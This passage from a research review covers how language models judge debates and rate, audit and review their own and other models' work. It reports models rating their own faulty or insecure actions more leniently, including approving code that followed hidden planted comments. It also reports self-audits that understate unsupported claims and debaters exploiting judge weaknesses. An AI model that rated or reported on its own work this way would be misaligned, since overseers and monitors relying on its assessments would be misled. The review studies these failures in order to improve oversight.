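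Two studies from 2024 made it clearer why it matters whether the judge has the same information as the debaters. According to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who lacked the source text, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Later work has used debate to train models. In one experiment, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, models cheated on the training goal less than they did with ordinary AI feedback.

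Carro and colleagues published the newest large test in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. They also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

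Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate result is encouraging because the judges had only the arguments to go on. But they were choosing between two statements, so guessing would give 50%, and 57.6% is not clearly above that in a group of 92 judges, the size that the percentages suggest. Debate may therefore have weakened the judges' false beliefs more than it helped them identify the truth. When the final question concerned a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

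Results were mixed when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models started with many more right answers than the human judges, which left fewer errors for a debate to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

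Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When people voted separately and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even when more judges were added. When copies of one model discussed the case as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

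## Models rating what they have just done

Many systems ask a model to score its work instead of revising it. A coding agent may write a change to a program and then rate whether the change is correct. An assistant with access to email may rate how risky a message is before sending it. The system can use the score to decide whether the action goes ahead, so a lenient rating may let a mistake through uncorrected. Ratings are also convenient for experiments, because researchers can show a model the same action in different parts of a conversation and compare the scores.

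### The same action in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a score. In the previous-turn version, the action is in the model's last message, and the user asks for a score in the next. In the same-turn version, the model produces the action and scores it in a single response.

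In one task, the models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated their correctness out of 10, and the projects' tests determined which fixes worked. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code that encouraged insecure code, such as an unsafe way of running commands. They kept only the fixes in which the model had followed the hidden comment, then asked how risky each fix was and whether to approve it. Other tasks involved leaked company documents, phishing emails, stories about moral dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

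Every model rated actions more favourably in at least some tasks when the conversation presented them as its own. The researchers call this self-attribution bias. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a hidden comment. In the document task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

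The bias raised the scores of faulty code more than those of working code, which made the two harder to tell apart, so a developer could not fully correct for it by setting a higher pass mark. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, its scores separated working fixes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating the riskiness of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

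### Why tests on prepared examples miss it

The bias was usually much weaker when a model rated another model's work, even if the conversation presented that work as the rater's own. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 in both self-attributed formats when rating GPT-5's fixes. Putting text in a model's turn is therefore often not enough to make the model lenient towards it.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model somehow recognises its own answer, and that producing an answer commits the model to it. They also note that a model may infer that an inserted answer is not its own. They did not identify the mechanism inside the model.

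Developers often test a monitor, a model that checks actions for errors or danger, on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Such a test could give an AUROC of 0.99 for a format that yields 0.89 when the monitor rates its own work. The developer might then choose a pass mark that lets through far more faulty code than expected. The two figures come from different raters, but GPT-5 also scored 0.99 in a new conversation, so a difference in ability does not explain the gap.

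The exceptions included some of the computer-use scenarios, where ratings shifted even though the researchers had written all the actions in advance. The results for prepared essays are hard to interpret because the paper describes favourable shifts as more common than harsh ones, but in its ranking, seven of the ten models are harsher on essays attributed to them.

Simply telling a model that it had written a piece of code had little effect on its scores. The researchers presented insecure code in a new conversation and attributed it to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A model's average scores typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 between these versions. This may be because the user still presents the code for inspection, and the conversation contains no earlier turn in which the model wrote it.

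### Three possible reasons for a high score

Suppose a model answers $64 to the coupon question and then rates that answer as correct. It may favour the answer's wording because it resembles the model's own style. It may still be misreading the shop's terms, so $64 looks right for the same reason as before. Or it may be staying consistent with the answer it already gave in the conversation.

These explanations predict different results. A model that favours its own style should rate its answer above an equally wrong one by another author, even in a new conversation that names no author. A model that still misreads the terms should also accept $64 in a new conversation, but it should accept the same mistake whoever wrote it. A model that is only staying consistent should catch the mistake in a new conversation but miss it when the answer is in its own turn.

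Khullar and colleagues isolated the effect of the conversation by keeping the action fixed and changing only where it appeared. When the same model rates identical code differently, neither style nor a lasting misunderstanding can explain the difference. GPT-5's near-perfect score in a new conversation also suggests that it could recognise most of its faulty fixes. The experiments with visible and hidden first answers also support an effect of the conversation, since seeing its own answer made a model more confident in it. However, consistency probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because it was usually much weaker for another model's code in the same position.

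### Does a model prefer its own writing?

Researchers studied self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over other output, before they studied the effect of conversational position. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own text and tended to favour it. Wataoka and colleagues attributed the preference to familiarity, because a model's own text contains words to which it would have assigned a high probability.

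A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later experiments focused on cases where the model's answer was worse. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may also be unsure which of two answers is better. Even a random vote would then favour its own wrong answer half the time, which looks like self-preference.

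Their solution was to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and see how the vote changed:

excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

The judge compares its own wrong answer and another model's wrong answer with the same better answer. On the MATH-500 problems it got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 54.1% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34.1% of the time, a difference of 20 points. Without the comparison to other models' answers, all 54.1% would have counted as bias. Llama-3.1-8B picked its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time but picked other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more often, so it showed no self-preference.

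Across nine datasets and 16 models, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The remaining bias tended to be stronger in larger models. GPT-4 did not show it when judging news summaries, and chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones.

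Two wrong answers may be wrong for different reasons, so some of the remaining preference could come from a shared misunderstanding. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. This suggests that agreement on the final answer isn't the only cause, and that the judge could also be favoring familiar wording or reasoning.

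Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

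Seven of the ten models gave higher average scores to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. After these changes, the average preference for a model's own selections was 0.003 points, effectively zero. Shared taste alone therefore produced no general self-preference. The experiment can't show whether models favour their own prose, because the selections contained no prose written by the models.

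Other results are mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' ratings with human ratings of the same answers and found no sign that judges from any of three model families favoured their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every judge it tested, all of which were models that handle both images and text.

### When a label does change the score

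Chae and colleagues also tested whether labels affect scores. They paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, then described each one to the judge as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, whoever had really made them. All ten judges favoured work labelled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for that work, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

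The effect is fairly close in size to the one in the finding that explicit labels hardly matter, although the two results seem to contradict each other. A difference of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale. The tasks also differ, because a story idea has no right answer, while insecure code has a fault that a model can identify. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores. Labels can therefore affect ratings, but there is no evidence that they cause shifts as large as those Khullar and colleagues saw when a model's action was in its own turn.

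### Accepting one's own errors in a new conversation

If a model shares the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer, having it judge the answer outside the original conversation should not help much. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six open models that answered questions about medical images. They collected more than 20,000 wrong answers and had every model judge all of them in new conversations, without telling it which model had written them. No model had an earlier answer in its context to stay consistent with, but all six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of the other models.

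The comparison adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. Depending on the judge, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. For example, if a judge accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and about 93% at 8.53.

A further test supports the idea of a shared misunderstanding. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models answer the same questions again without seeing their first attempts. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A model that would repeat a mistake is poorly placed to catch it. Style may also contribute, because the models were judging errors written in their own words.

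Jin and colleagues tested models on 1,200 answers, half of them right, and found that the models favoured their own answers, especially the wrong ones. On average, a model accepted its own right answers about 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and its own wrong answers about 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The difference between the two gaps was 7.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.21 to 11.97.

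That difference is weaker evidence than the odds ratios. It is significant for the six models together, but not for any single model after correction for multiple tests. Much of it comes from Gemma-4, whose preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers, compared with an average of about 3.3 points for the other five. The comparison also can't fully separate a shared misunderstanding from a general preference. A model that works through a question again will tend to agree with its earlier answer whether that answer was right or wrong, so some of the preference for right answers may be unrelated to style.

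When the models' verdicts were used as feedback in a five-round loop, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval. At most 5.9% ended up right on any dataset.

In a new conversation, GPT-5 could usually identify its faulty code, but these much smaller models often accepted their own medical errors. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or both. It matters because reviewing work in a new conversation can remove the pressure to stay consistent but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

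### Accepting a fix that a program has checked

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave models a specific fix to judge instead of asking them for a score. The drafts broke simple instructions, such as a requirement to include a certain word or write everything in capital letters. A program confirmed that each fix made the draft follow an instruction it had broken, without breaking any others. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the fix in the same conversation, and a different model judged the same fix in a new conversation.

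The models that wrote the drafts were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Across 85 drafts, they rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own work, while the other models rejected 20.4% of the same fixes. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so the models showed no detectable reluctance to accept corrections to their own work.

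The comparison has a weakness, because the other models differed widely in strictness. The four models that wrote the fixes each rejected between 14% and 18% of them, while the other models rejected between 9% and 44%. The gap therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers compared. Guey and Bougault say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they tested no frontier models.

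Even so, this result is compatible with self-attribution bias. A proposed fix draws attention to a particular fault, whereas a model rating its own code has to notice the fault itself. In the coupon example, a model might approve $64 when asked for a score, but accept $70 when shown a version that subtracts the coupon first. When models rejected a fix to their own work, 38 of their 39 stated reasons identified a supposed flaw in the fix, and only one was a preference for the original. These reasons may not be what caused the decisions, but there was little sign that the models were attached to their drafts.

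### Scores that rise, and models that report on themselves

According to Guey and Bougault, the earlier paper *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu et al., 2024) found that self-refinement amplified models' bias towards their own output in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. A rising self-score during a review loop may therefore reflect growing leniency rather than better work. The study tested an earlier generation of models, and later work on hard questions gives reason to check how much of any such bias comes from uncertainty.

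People might also use self-ratings to choose between models. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and asked for personal texts, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Each model then marked the claims in its own text that the three facts didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, judged the same texts. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about which ones were unsupported.

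Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, according to the outside judge. Qwen3-8B marked 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge marked 48.7% of them, the highest share. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

This result is tentative because it covers only 12 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, which includes zero, or no relationship. The judge's figures also cover a narrow range, from 35.1% to 48.7%, so small differences can change the ranking. Leaving out Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the two models with the lowest self-reported rates, weakens the correlation in the published figures to about −0.33.

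Some models probably apply the label "unsupported" more strictly than others, which would help explain the pattern. Within a single model, the self-audits still helped identify the texts with more unsupported claims, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.83. A developer could therefore use a model's self-audits to decide which of its texts to check first, but not to decide whether that model is more reliable than another.

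### Leniency after an earlier repair

A conversation can also affect how a model rates work it did not write. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three open models to check mathematics solutions that people had confirmed were correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. In some conversations, the model had already checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. In others, the earlier exchange was about the same length but was unrelated to checking.

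The earlier check and repair reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The earlier solution, like the later one, was not the model's own, so this result doesn't show that fixing its own work makes a model more lenient towards the work of others. The two Qwen models had usually found nothing wrong in the earlier check, so they often had nothing to repair.

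Fewer false alarms could mean better judgement or a greater reluctance to report errors. To find out which, the researchers also tested the models on solutions that contained errors. The check and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points in the three models compared with no earlier exchange, and lowered the detection of real errors by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. The models had mainly become more reluctant to report errors, and their ability to tell good solutions from bad ones had not detectably improved.

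The leniency was useful here. The researchers read 50 of the false alarms raised by one model, Ministral-3-14B, and found that 41 were simply wrong. A model that already missed many errors would have gained less from becoming more lenient. When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, false alarms still fell, but overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

The effect does not extend to every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models because changing the prompt's framing barely affected their false alarms, and in one of them the earlier repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. The three main models showed no detectable difference when told that they, and not another model, would have to repair any errors. As in the coding experiments, the earlier conversation mattered more than a statement about who was responsible.

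## Review in a new session or by another model

If an earlier conversation can make a model's review lenient, a user can paste the finished work into a new session or give it to a different model. A new session removes self-attribution bias but adds no knowledge. A different model may add knowledge the first one lacks, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

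*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, describes an early version of this idea. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked where she was born, the model correctly answered Chicago, and it removed her from the final list.

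In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and their answers in response to one prompt, with the draft in its context. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. The researchers expected that a model would repeat its draft's mistakes if it could see the draft. They tested this on Llama 65B. The figures are the percentage of list entries or biographical facts that were correct.

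| Task | No checking | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | 17 | 29 | 32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Short biographies | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped each time, although some differences are small and each list test had only about 55 questions. For the biographies, adding a step that compared each new answer with the draft raised the score further, to 71.4%. The model has to see the draft for that step, so a draft in the context may do less harm once the model also has an independent answer to compare it with.

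The lists improved mostly because the model deleted entries. In the version that did best on birthplaces, the model answered all the questions together without the draft. The average number of wrong entries per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right entries also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The method works because the model can often answer a separate question correctly even when its draft gets the same fact wrong. Only about 17% of the birthplace entries were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions about them correctly. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version did better with open questions (22%) than with yes-or-no questions (19%). A yes-or-no question repeats the draft's claim in the new prompt, and in Dhuliawala and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether they were right or wrong.

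The model still writes the questions while looking at the draft, so it is unlikely to write one about a premise it treats as correct. In the coupon example, it might write "What is 30% of $120?" and correctly answer $36 without checking the order of the steps.

### A new session for the whole review

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a simpler procedure that anyone can use, which is to start a new session, paste in the finished work and ask for a review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a business-day counter treat Saturday as a working day. Claude then reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions.

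Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a text has five planted errors and the reviewer reports four problems, two of which match planted errors, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. Missed errors and false alarms both lower F1. The table shows averages in percent.

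| Review | What the model sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| New session | The work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Review in a new session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). It also did 1.5 points better than a single review in the same session, but that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.26).

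The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a significant lead for the new session over all three alternatives. Song later checked the records and found that for one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that run because the findings might not have been the model's real output. It was also the lowest-scoring of the three runs, and with it included the lead would still be significant (*p* = 0.043). The new session had come first only in run 1, where it scored 37.2%, against 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs. Song has withdrawn the original claim that a new session beats an ordinary self-review.

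The surviving result is weakened by the prompt that Song specified for the second review, which told the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. That review produced about as many findings as a single review did (5.5 and 5.6 per text), so the score probably covers only the second list. If so, an error that the model caught the first time and didn't repeat would count as missed. Language may also have affected the scores, because the new sessions mostly replied in English and the same-session reviews in Korean. A program matched the findings partly by comparing their words with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

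This benefit is much smaller than the one GPT-5 showed when it rated its own code in a new conversation. The planted errors may explain part of the difference, since models were usually less lenient towards inserted work than towards work they had just produced. But Song cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source. Planted errors can therefore produce a strong effect in some models.

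Song also used new sessions to review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including contradictory numbers, and another found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. But the published first version credited Tsui with figures that Tsui's paper doesn't contain. Song removed them after checking every citation against its source. That check is a form of external feedback, which a new session does not supply.

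### Why more rounds added false alarms

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether two fresh reviews help more than one, using the same 30 texts but with nearly all reviews in Korean. In two conditions, the first reviewer wrote follow-up questions, and a second reviewer in another session saw either the questions alone or the questions with answers from a session playing the author. In a third condition, the second reviewer saw only the text.

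| Reviews | Planted errors found per text | False alarms per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Two, second sees questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3% |
| Two, second sees questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Two, independent | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

The single review scores higher here than in the first experiment because Song used a better program to match findings to errors, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

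When the reviewer and author exchanged questions and answers, the second round added about nine false alarms for each new error found. Song attributes this to pressure on the reviewer to report something after finding the easier errors. Some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the text. Song concludes that one round is best.

That conclusion depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed error. Two independent reviews found the most planted errors, and for software that controls a medical device, finding one more error could justify ten wasted checks. The scoring also put repeated reviews at a disadvantage by counting duplicates against precision, since two independent reviewers will report some of the same errors. Excluding duplicates narrows the gap but doesn't close it. About a third of the single review's findings then matched a planted error,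 compared with about a quarter for the two independent reviews.

### When a different model helps

In October 2026, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, added reviewers from other companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the earlier Claude reviews, this made 900 sessions under ten conditions. These are the F1 scores in percent for reviews in a new session:

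| Reviewer | Saw the work only | Also saw the original request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |

None of these scores differed significantly from Claude's score of 28.6% when it saw only the work, and the lightweight model scored no higher than Claude. These results give no clear evidence that changing the model helps in a single review.

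A second model looked more useful when its review was added to the first model's. In the first run, two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%), a significant difference. However, GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

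The overlap between the two reviewers helps to show how independent they were. In that run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If each had caught errors independently, the expected number found by at least one of them would be

150 × (1 − (1 − 56/150) × (1 − 64/150)) ≈ 96.

They actually found 85, so they missed the same errors more often than independent reviewers would. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

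Which model scored higher depended on the kind of text. On code, Claude scored 40.7% when it saw only the work, and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 40.7% to 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten texts of each kind are too few to be conclusive. Changing models also introduced a new type of false alarm, caused by gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge. By a rough keyword count, these made up about 9% of the other models' false alarms, and most were reports that a real Claude feature or tool didn't exist.

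Song then checked whether mixing models also helped in public data from another error-detection test, which used models from 2024. The mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. The data differed too much from the main experiment for this to count as a failed replication, but the result doesn't support a general rule that two models are better than one.

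### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they could easily acquire the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A strong second reviewer may therefore know more than a weak one but make errors more similar to the first model's.

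Models sometimes fail the same questions because those questions are hard for everyone, rather than because the models share a misconception. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) analysed 27,842 test items and found substantial agreement between models, with a median of 0.498 on a scale where 0 is chance. After adjusting for item difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is close to zero. A later test of ten models found a small remaining link between different families.

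This is a good reason not to treat every overlap as a common blind spot. But the statistical adjustment estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results. If nearly all models believe the same falsehood, the question looks difficult, and the adjustment removes the shared blind spot from the measurement. For someone who relies on a second model, the practical problem is the same whether the models share a misconception or the question is hard, because both reviewers miss the error. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since a person may easily spot a misconception that the models share but struggle with a question that is hard for everyone.

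Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, then compared the results with the original human reviews. One model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, but the combined scores of eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated with one another as people's were. Even with all eight reviews pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

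Letting the models read one another's reviews did not fix this. Their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Debating copies of a model can likewise reach a consensus without becoming more accurate. Nine models also acted as the official who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and prompts that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

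The comparison here is with human opinion, which can be wrong, and the main measure of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for sound objections that no human had raised. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of journal articles beat unusually good human ones on every measure they could construct. Both results can be true, because a model may write a better review than a person and still overlook the same points as seven other models, in which case the eighth review adds little.

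Models seem most likely to miss human concerns about something absent or unjustified. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Three AI review tools each reproduced 1.3% to 3.9% of 1,912 concerns people had raised, and together they reproduced 6.9%. Missing content was the subject of 24.6% of the human comments but only 5.4% of the AI comments, which more often dealt with formatting and broken references.

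### What planted errors can and cannot measure

Models do much better in tests with planted errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models detect errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. When a paper contained a single planted error, early reasoning models found it about 30% of the time. By February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%, about eighteen months after the early results.

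Models have improved so much that older figures for error detection are a poor guide to how current models perform. This improvement doesn't fully explain why Song's reviewers found so few errors, because Song tested models from early 2026, when the best models already found most errors in the economics test. Song's texts contained five errors each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that detection gets worse when a paper contains more than one. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding which papers a person should check. The 99% figure doesn't account for false alarms, which the researchers measured with an earlier model.

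Different models can also catch different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting information from the papers. The test did not measure false alarms, which pooling so many reviews would probably increase.

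Planting errors in a paper lets experimenters calculate what share of them a reviewer finds, which they can't do for real errors because nobody has a complete list of those. Someone still has to decide whether a vague comment counts as finding an error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of models made those decisions. One of the researchers independently judged 132 of them for a single astrophysics paper and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, only the panel counted the error as found, so the detection rate was 34.8% by the panel's count and 31.1% by the researcher's.

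A more basic limitation is that whoever plants an error can recognize it as one, and a capable reviewer may too. Suppose a model reads the shop's terms correctly and calculates $70, and an experimenter changes the working to apply the discount first. The model will probably notice, because the altered version contradicts its own reading. A model that had misread the terms would find nothing wrong with the same working. A planted error therefore tests whether a reviewer can spot a departure from its own understanding, not whether it can catch mistakes caused by its own misconceptions.

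A reviewer can therefore score well on a test and still miss many of the errors that self-review most needs to catch. Suppose it catches 99% of slips but only 10% of errors that come from its own misconceptions. It would score 99% on a test that plants only slips. But if 30% of the real errors in its work come from misconceptions, it would catch only about 72% of all the real errors (0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10%).

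This problem is acute in Song's comparison between models, because Claude wrote the texts, planted the errors and served as one of the reviewers. Claude could recognise the planted errors as errors, at least when it created them. Any misconceptions of its own that it wrote into the texts were not on the list of planted errors, so if GPT-5.4 pointed one out, the scoring counted it as a false alarm. The experiment may therefore understate how much a different model helps, although nobody has checked how many of the false alarms were real defects.

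Testing a reviewer on its own misconceptions requires errors that it made without any prompting, like those in the experiment on medical images.

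## Which conditions separate correction from repetition

A reviewer that catches some mistakes can still lower accuracy if it changes too many right answers to wrong ones. A short calculation gives the number it can change this way before accuracy falls. The calculation also makes remedies easier to compare, because some lead to more corrections while others mainly protect right answers.

### The condition for a net gain

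As before, let *a* be the accuracy before a review. The correction rate *c* (the share of wrong answers that become right) and the spoiling rate *s* (the share of right answers that become wrong) are the recovery and harm rates that Zhang uses. After the review, the right answers are the ones it kept plus the ones it corrected:

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is higher than *a* if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*, which means

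*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a review corrects 20% of its mistakes. The review raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than nine times the spoiling rate (0.9 / 0.1 = 9), which means spoiling less than about 2.2% of the right answers. If it spoils 2%, accuracy rises slightly, to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.902, but if it spoils 5%, accuracy falls to 0.875.

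The required ratio rises quickly as models become more accurate. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that it is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95%. At 95% accuracy, a review that fixed every mistake would still lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one in 19 right answers.

Reitich also shows that we can learn little about the two rates from the usual before-and-after scores. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly before its first review and 183 after it. The review could have corrected none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17, so the correction rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

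### Measuring the rates and changing the prompt

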